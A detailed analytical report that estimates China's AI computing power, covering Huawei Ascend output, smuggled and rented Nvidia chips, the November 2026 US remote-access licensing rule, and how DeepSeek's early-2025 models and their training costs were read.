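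Both sites grow in large steps, so the ratio jumps whenever either one opens a new building. Epoch's dated entries for the two sites give the following:

| Date | Horinger (H100e) | Colossus 2 (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2026 | 41,000 | 556,000 | 7.4% |
| Mid-June 2026 | 41,000 | 1,112,000 | 3.7% |
| Mid-August 2026 | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 7.3% |
| Late November 2026 | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
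| Late December 2026 (projected) | 104,000 | 1,475,000 | 7.1% |
| Late February 2027 (projected) | 104,000 | 1,824,000 | 5.7% |

The December row assumes that Colossus 2 doesn't grow in the meantime. The uncertainty about Horinger's capacity changes the ratio more than the choice of date does. If Colossus 2 has 1,475,000 H100e, Horinger has 2.4% of that at the low end of its interval and 9.6% at the high end. Colossus 2 is at least ten times larger on all of these figures.

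The Colossus 2 figure is also better supported than the Horinger one. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, lists the first cluster at about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW. Epoch had separately counted 121 chillers in a satellite image, enough to cool about 200 MW. Epoch has no comparable document for Horinger.

Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's power capacity but only 5.5% of its computing capacity, mostly because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and another of Huawei's at Wuhu. A fifth AI building, due in early 2028, would bring Horinger to 141,000 H100e. One report mentions an eventual 50 buildings, but Epoch has not confirmed this.

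### 200,000 chips or 805,000

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for export controls, testified at a hearing on "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). He gave the official figure for Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips that year as "at or below 200,000" and expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes this figure and his warning against "a false sense of security".

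Kessler called the figure "our assessment" but did not explain its basis, which could have been intelligence, company records, or an analyst's own estimate. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) described the testimony as a response to lawmakers' concerns that China was gaining ground. Kessler has some interest in showing that the export controls he oversees work, although his warning about complacency did not serve that interest.

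Private analysts were already publishing much higher numbers. In May, the bank Mizuho forecast "700k+ units" across three versions of the Ascend 910, as reported in Wccftech's *Huawei Will Likely Sell Over 700,000 Units of Its Ascend 910*. In September, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) projected 805,000 Ascends for the year in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and said the 200,000 figure was wrong by a wide margin. Epoch AI also collected a Bernstein estimate of 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and the 910C, and a Bloomberg report of about 300,000 910Cs.

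The best later figure for all of 2025 comes from the market research firm IDC, which put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000 AI chips, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei's plans put production at 800,000. SemiAnalysis's figure was within 1% of IDC's, Mizuho's minimum was about 14% below it, and Kessler's figure was about a quarter of it.

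SemiAnalysis had the advantage of publishing when two-thirds of the year had passed. Epoch's agreement adds little, because Epoch says it relied on SemiAnalysis's numbers as the most detailed available. IDC is a more useful check, although press reports of its data don't explain how it counted.

Analysts agree less about the mix of chips than about the total number. Epoch's best estimate for 2025 is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's even split between the two chips would be about 390,000 H100 equivalents at Epoch's conversion rates. That is outside Epoch's interval, which may be too narrow.

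### Could the two numbers mean different things?

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The 910B has one large processor die and the 910C has two, so counting dies instead of finished chips could change an estimate by up to a factor of two, but Kessler's and SemiAnalysis's estimates differ by a factor of four. SemiAnalysis also counted finished chips, which needed about 1.46 million dies, so converting its estimate to dies would widen the gap.

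The word "capacity" might account for more, because a factory's capacity is what it can make in a year, whereas shipments can include goods assembled from parts already in storage. Huawei had a very large store of parts. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported that Huawei had obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Export controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and every one contained TSMC dies.

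The dies TSMC made could have supplied all of Huawei's output. Huawei would have needed about 2.0 million dies to make the chips SemiAnalysis estimates for 2024 and 2025. If a fifth of chips fail during assembly, as Epoch assumes, it would have used about 2.5 million, still fewer than TSMC had made. Huawei also used dies from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but it would not have needed many of them to reach these totals. A figure of 200,000 chips with Chinese-made dies is therefore compatible with a total of 805,000.

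Epoch similarly suggests that Kessler may have meant only chips from an entirely Chinese supply chain. That seems too strict, because the chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies could barely make in 2025. An entirely Chinese total would probably have been far below 200,000. It is more plausible that Kessler counted chips with SMIC dies, whoever made the memory. If SemiAnalysis is right that the government had examined Ascends containing TSMC dies, officials knew about the imported dies and may have deliberately left those chips out of the count. But Kessler did not mention excluding them in the quoted remarks.

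Even for SMIC alone, 200,000 is low as a limit on what its factories could physically make. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the size used in the 910C. Mizuho estimated that about 30% of SMIC's dies worked, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). That leaves 24 good dies per wafer. Each 910C uses two dies, so making 200,000 would take about 16,700 wafers, or 1,400 a month. SemiAnalysis's conservative estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity was 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so Huawei would have needed about 3% of it. But SMIC was still increasing its output and gave most of its capacity to phone chips, which were better business, so 200,000 is more believable as a forecast of how much it would actually make for Huawei.

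Nvidia drew attention to Huawei's stock of TSMC dies in a report on export controls. In 2026, Lennart Heim, the chip researcher who doubted how much satellite images could reveal, asked The Wire China why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips itself. This is a good argument about 2024, when Huawei was buying the dies, but it is weaker for late 2025, because SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have enough capacity by then that processor dies would no longer be the bottleneck.

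### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies placed beside the processor, and it supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip busy. A 910C needs eight stacks of the kind Huawei had stored. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues, and Chinese companies ended up with about 13 million.

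The memory shortage cannot explain Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips for 2025. Epoch assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, about 10.4 million, and used about 7.6 million of them on chips it made in late 2024 and 2025. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs after assembly losses. Huawei therefore had enough memory for several times Kessler's number, although SemiAnalysis believed that a lack of memory stopped it from making many more than 805,000.

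SemiAnalysis also used public financial accounts to find a leak in the controls. Revenue at CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor in Greater China, rose sharply just after the controls took effect. SemiAnalysis believes CoAsia was selling memory to the design company Faraday, which had it attached to a cheap processor with weak solder and shipped to China, where buyers could remove the memory. SemiAnalysis says it told people privately in January 2025, before publishing. In the same article, it urged the intelligence agencies to track HBM smuggling, so a private firm was offering the government a lead.

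The government may well have a better count of Huawei's chips than the one Kessler gave, but outsiders don't know whether it does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express the hope that Washington secretly maintains a credible estimate of Chinese computing power.

SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was less accurate. It expected Huawei's output to fall, because the memory stockpile would run out and CXMT, China's main memory maker, could supply only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips. Epoch now estimates 1.5 million, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. SemiAnalysis was nearly right about the domestic memory, which Epoch thinks will support about 240,000 chips. But Huawei designed a new chip, the Ascend 950PR, that appears to use slower and more plentiful memory,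 and it planned to ship 750,000 of them.

The new chips are also weaker. An Ascend 950 performs about half as many operations per second as an H100, while a 910C performs about three-quarters as many. Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100e, about two-thirds more computing power than in 2025 from nearly twice as many chips. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e.

The 950 should also make it easier to judge SMIC's capacity. Huawei expects to rely on SMIC much more heavily for its dies, and each chip uses two. If Huawei ships the roughly 1.07 million 950s that Epoch estimates, SMIC will probably have made around 2 million working dies for them in a year. These dies are about 400 square millimeters, compared with 665 for the 910C's, so SMIC can fit more on each wafer and a smaller share will have defects. Even so, making about that many would suggest that SMIC's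 capacity had grown very quickly since Kessler testified, or that the 200,000 estimate was too low from the start.

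## Smuggled and rented chips in China's total computing power

Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use Nvidia chips, some bought legally, some smuggled, and some rented in foreign data centers. Nvidia's financial reports show the legal purchases fairly well. But smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies seldom say who rents their machines, so researchers have to estimate the numbers of smuggled and rented chips from incomplete evidence in court cases and news reports.

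The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that complied, but in April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for one of them, the H20. Each restriction gave Chinese buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

### Early estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers were moving relatively few AI chips into China but expected larger operations to follow. Its 2025 report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gave a much higher estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

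The CNAS researchers extrapolated their estimate from known cases, most of which came from six news outlets. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Judging by the listings that mentioned stock, the sellers had about 100,000 H100s between them. CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable. A seller can advertise chips he doesn't have, and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

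Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in China at about 25,000. That is within CNAS's range but less than a fifth of its median. Both figures could be right if the officials were counting only chips that investigators had traced.

### Following chips out of the supply chain

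The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each of these points.

For the supply-chain end, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power:

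- **Supermicro, about 141,000 H100e.** American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment says that most of them went on to China, but it explicitly traces only $510 million worth.
- **Megaspeed, about 111,000 H100e.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may be in a warehouse or in somebody else's data center.

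If the explicitly traced Supermicro shipments were the only ones to reach China, and Megaspeed's missing chips never did, the documented total would drop to about 60,000 H100e. But journalists and prosecutors surely haven't found every case, so the true total could be far higher than 282,000.

Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results. A simplified version shows which input matters most. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with half of Megaspeed's missing chips and everything in the ten smaller cases. That makes about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that about 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which leaves about 152,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

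| Share that has come to light | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1,520,000 |

These totals are close to Epoch's result for this method, a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

Epoch's median detection rate of 25% draws on studies of other hidden crimes, which suggest that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch argues that smuggling rings are easier to detect than single shipments are to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That argument is reasonable, but the analogy with tax evasion and fraud is loose. Epoch also gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote.

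### Counting from the Chinese market

The other half of the estimate starts from sellers in China, whom reporters can find and interview because trading in these chips is legal there. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to stock the chips. One vendor described orders of 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another a single order of 2,000.

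Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method it takes from CNAS. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each gives a total of 120,000. Epoch then adds about a fifth to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

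Epoch allows for much larger vendors from April to July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable. The Financial Times had reported that sellers sold over $1 billion of restricted chips in those months, nearly $400 million of it through one company. The most popular chip was the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. This is why Epoch's total is much larger in H100e (663,000) than in chips (466,000).

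Epoch's estimate based on the resale market has a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then combines this with its estimate based on documented diversions, which gets more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, about a third of the AI compute in China was smuggled, and at the top of the interval more than half was.

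The combined interval looks too narrow. Its lower end is higher than the lower end of either estimate, because averaging two random draws makes extreme results rarer. That would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were unrelated, but both estimates depend on what reporters found, and some cases appear in both lists. The $1 billion that the Financial Times described may also include servers from the Supermicro case.

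Epoch's 2024 estimate of 169,000 chips is close to the CNAS figure, but this agreement is weak evidence because Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for the resale market.

### Customs records

Trade statistics could provide a check that doesn't depend on reporters. Every shipment between two countries should appear in the records of both, so analysts can compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. If China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded sending to China, the gap might point to smuggling.

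An exporter breaking American rules has good reason to misdescribe a shipment in Malaysia, but the Chinese importer has little reason to do so. CNAS found reports of smugglers labeling chips as tea or toys. A gap between Malaysia's export figures and China's import figures could therefore be a sign of smuggling, but it could also have an innocent explanation. China's customs service records where goods were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong counts as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

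A $1 billion gap made up entirely of AI servers would represent roughly 44,000 to 65,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch's cases. Adding it to the documented cases could count some servers twice.

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time on December 3, 2026 that smugglers had taken its advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee with regret that he believed the smuggling was continuing, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

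Huang still denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

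Huang's admission that smuggling happens deserves more weight than the denials, because Nvidia had commercial and legal reasons not to make it. But researchers disagreed about the size of the trade, and the admission doesn't help settle that question.

The Megaspeed denial affects the estimate more. Removing Megaspeed's chips from the simplified calculation above lowers the middle estimate from about 610,000 H100e to 430,000. But "no proof" is far from showing that the chips stayed out of China, and the Justice Department is also investigating.

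### ChinaTalk's two totals

ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute available to China, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria added up four sources:

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
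| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The smuggling row starts from CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 and treats each as an H100. Epoch interprets that estimate as including many older A100s, which would make it only about 103,000 H100e. Zakaria's own simulation for 2025 gave 240,000 before news of the Supermicro case broke and 312,000 afterward, so one indictment raised the estimate for the whole country by 30%.

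The next day, Nick Corvino published a second estimate in ChinaTalk, based on the work Chinese chips do. He calculated that answering users' requests kept about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. He assumed that chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 installed. Training adds 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's fleet is in use at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. That implies a fleet of 2.8 million H100e, almost exactly Zakaria's total.

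The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. Corvino's answer depends on his 20% figure, which he drew from conversations and the range others commonly propose. At 30% his answer would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at any given moment, so dividing it by the share of the fleet that is busy counts them again. The compute actually running averages only about 270,000 H100e over a year, and dividing that by 20% gives about 1.4 million.

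The two totals also measure different things. Corvino describes the fleet as every chip China has ever purchased, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without the rentals, Zakaria's total is about 1.8 million.

Low utilization is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese developers say. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. Both could be true if the idle chips are weak, hard to program or held by organizations that have little use for them, but it would be odd for four-fifths of the fleet to sit unused while leading laboratories ran short.

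A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, near Zakaria's total for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000 H100s, less than half of Zakaria's total.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but until November 2026 they could rent them with few restrictions. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s. Those B200s are equal to about 38,000 H100e, nearly half of Epoch's estimate for Horinger.

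The Carnegie examples contradict ChinaTalk's suggestion that the delay in sending data over such distances probably rules out large training runs abroad. The chips in a training run mostly communicate with others in the same building, so the engineers' distance from them matters little. Another reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese rules against sending user data overseas are a bigger obstacle.

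The widest estimate, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, comes from King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* The upper end is all the compute available for rent, so Chinese companies could only be using that much if nobody else were renting any. King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, removing the compute that American AI laboratories use left 11 million, and further deductions left 9 million.

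The lower end adds up the Chinese rentals that journalists and company disclosures have revealed. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that total, if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of 1,026,000 is higher partly because it includes a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Both estimates rely on the same kind of reporting, so they could easily miss the same deals. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

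It can also be hard to tell whether a chip is smuggled or rented. If Megaspeed's missing chips are in another Southeast Asian data center with Chinese customers, Epoch may be counting some chips as smuggled that belong in the rental estimate, though China would be able to use them either way.

Satellite images help little here because they don't identify a site's customers. Reporting by The New York Times revealed that a company called Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, according to Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

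### The November 2026 licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, extended them to rented chips on November 19, 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that a data center anywhere will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with headquarters in China. A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a license.

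Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or just over four of the Nvidia racks used in the Abilene calculation. Any of the large deals reported by journalists would exceed it many times over.

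The rule should produce three sets of records:

- **Existing services.** Data centers that already supply this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".
- **New exports.** Applicants for licenses will have to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership.
- **Risky destinations.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report those sales.

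If companies comply, the Commerce Department will have a list to replace much of the guesswork about rentals. The public probably won't see it, because American law generally keeps license applications confidential. Until now, the government may not have known much more about the rentals than outsiders did. King was not aware of any cloud company that shared its Chinese rental figures with the government, and BIS did not quantify the rentals when it announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

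The list will have gaps. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, and a customer could claim that exemption and use the chips for something else. Smaller rentals are below the threshold unless an operator links several sites together. A Chinese company could also rent through a front company, as smugglers do when they buy chips. Malaysia may start keeping its own records. Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported a week before the rule that the government was considering a law to do so.

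### What investigators and intelligence agencies could add

Indictments provide the best evidence about individual smuggling operations because prosecutors have invoices and messages that reporters rarely see. But they arrive late. In the Supermicro case, BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the public learned of the allegations. Indictments also provide little evidence of how many operations remain undiscovered.

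Subpoenas could settle narrower questions. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and that senators raised the possibility of subpoenaing its board. Nvidia's inspection records and correspondence might show what happened to Megaspeed's missing chips. Records from cloud companies would improve the rental estimate the most, since a company knows whom it bills, although a customer may be a front for somebody else.

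Classified collection could help measure the detection rate, the number on which Epoch's estimate mostly depends. Suppose an agency intercepted brokers' messages and learned of 20 smuggling operations without any help from court records or the press. If five of them had already become public, the detection rate would be about 25%. If only two had, it would be about 10%, and Epoch's median would be much too low. No public tracker can draw such a sample. Large, careless smugglers are probably easier for both spies and reporters to find, though, so the sample would make the rate look too high.

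American agencies may not have tried hard to find out until recently. In June 2025 CNAS was still urging the director of national intelligence to make collection on export control enforcement a top priority. Officials have since alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips, so the government appears to have traced at least some chips to their users. But tracing one developer's chips doesn't reveal the national total, and no agency has published one.

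## DeepSeek's models of January 2025

DeepSeek, the developer that officials accused of using smuggled chips, is a small company from Hangzhou. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading, spun it off in May 2023. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. In January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 performed roughly as well as o1, the first well-known reasoning model, which OpenAI had announced in September 2024. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight and cheap to use.

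On January 27, American technology stocks fell sharply and Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Many investors had concluded that good models would no longer need so many chips. In Washington, people from both the new and old administrations called DeepSeek a wake-up call, although the company had described V3 and its training in a public report a month earlier.

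### What anyone could have read

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | High-Flyer invests in 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, before the export controls |
| 2023 | High-Flyer spins off DeepSeek, and Chinese media profile it |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 |
| Autumn 2024 | American military personnel start downloading DeepSeek code |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of R1 online |
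| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and a report on its training |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 27 | Nvidia loses $589 billion in value |
| January 28 | The Pentagon's IT agency moves to block DeepSeek's website |

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that the signs were there "if one knew where to look". It cites the 2023 profiles, which described DeepSeek's plans to build AGI, its location in Beijing's technology district and its "massive" office of 1,950 square meters. These were weak signals, since plenty of startups say they want to build AGI and an office that size has room for perhaps 200 people. High-Flyer's 10,000 chips were much better evidence that the company was serious, for anyone who knew about them.

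DeepSeek's own publications were an even better source. V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, a method that cuts by about 93% the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation. According to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, many leading American laboratories noticed it. SemiAnalysis had been writing about DeepSeek for months and told its readers that R1 was not really news to people who followed the field closely.

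Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence agencies, joined a meeting of the university's AI faculty a couple of weeks after the first press coverage. In a Hoover Institution podcast (2025), she recalled that DeepSeek had not surprised any of them, because they too had been following it for a couple of years.

It is less clear that anyone at the Pentagon had noticed. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, reports that military personnel began downloading an earlier release of DeepSeek's code in autumn 2024, and that security teams raised no concern because they didn't realize the code was Chinese. Staff connected to the new chatbot in January, for at least two days before the block. The Cipher Brief's piece cites reports that employees had used the chatbot by autumn 2024, and infers that some national security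 staff knew early on what it could do. The original story supports much less, since the downloads show that some people found the code useful, but not that anyone had assessed the company behind it.

### What V3's $5.6 million paid for

V3's training cost was the figure that alarmed investors most. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for an hour). The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

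The stated amount of compute is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of them, about 37 billion, for each token (a short piece of text). Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Spread over the 2.788 million GPU hours DeepSeek reported, the estimated training compute comes to about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, around a sixth of an H800's top speed at 8-bit precision. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) made a similar calculation with its own formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure. Neither calculation can rule out a false report, because although anyone can count V3's parameters from the public weights,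 only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used.

V3 was also a real advance in efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about the same or worse and took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on the better H100. V3 needed about one-eleventh of that chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, training Llama would have cost about $62 million.

Many people mistakenly compared V3's $5.6 million with the total that American companies spend on AI. DeepSeek had stated that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* originally said that "the cited numbers are not yet true". A note added later explained that this mostly referred to how the public read the numbers, since DeepSeek had been open about what they left out.

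Gregory Allen said in written testimony to the House science committee that the figure omitted hundreds of experiments that DeepSeek needed to run before the final one. He also said it omitted post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, but this is only partly right. The total included about 5,000 GPU hours of post-training for V3 but not the further training that turned V3 into R1.

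Public estimates of what DeepSeek spent differ widely because they cover different things. *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich, 2025) cited outside estimates closer to $100 million that include engineering and other accumulated costs. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and put the cost of all its servers at about $1.6 billion.

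| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Renting chips for V3's official training |
| About $100 million | Training plus engineering and other accumulated costs |
| About $1.6 billion | All the servers that DeepSeek can use, some of which High-Flyer uses for trading |

The $1.6 billion figure is nearly 300 times V3's stated cost, but treating it as the price of one model would be just as misleading. It also rests on SemiAnalysis's belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and the firm refers readers to a paid product for the details.

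Some accounts also overstated the number of chips. In The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, Chip Usher, who runs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, cited published reports that DeepSeek had used about 50,000 H800s, and said it had trained V3 in two months. With that many chips, the training would have taken 56 hours, whereas a two-month run implies about 1,900 chips. Usher had probably seen an estimate of DeepSeek's whole fleet, of which SemiAnalysis thought only about 10,000 were H800s.

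DeepSeek did not initially publish R1's own cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that it left the compute out of the R1 paper because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek said in September 2025 that the extra training had cost only $294,000, which, if true, makes that explanation less likely. In January, investors had neither figure and judged R1 largely by the cost of V3.

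Public analysts corrected the record quickly. On January 25, two days before the market fell, ChinaTalk published *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), an interview that Schneider said he was rushing out because "terrible takes can't stand uncorrected". SemiAnalysis published its account on January 31. But the V3 report had been public for a month and investors still misread it, so publishing the right information was not enough to prevent the panic.

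### Who was surprised, and by what

The day after the fall, Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that DeepSeek seemed to have surprised the administration as well as investors. The Cipher Brief reported that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called DeepSeek a "wake-up call to the American AI industry" and said the National Security Council was reviewing it. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, agreed in PBS's *What Does China’s DeepSeek AI Mean For U.S. National Security?* (2025) that it was a wake-up call, and said AI was "a race we can lose".

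These remarks are weaker evidence of an intelligence failure than they first appear. Leavitt was talking about industry, and Neuberger did not say in the interview that she had been surprised. Trump's officials had been in office for only a week, so most readers of any warning an agency sent in November or December would have been Biden's staff.

Senator Mark Warner's reaction is more informative, because he was vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had access to secret briefings. He was still asking that week whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). He may have had reasons not to show what he knew. But answering his question didn't require secret sources, since anyone could use R1 and independent testers could run it.

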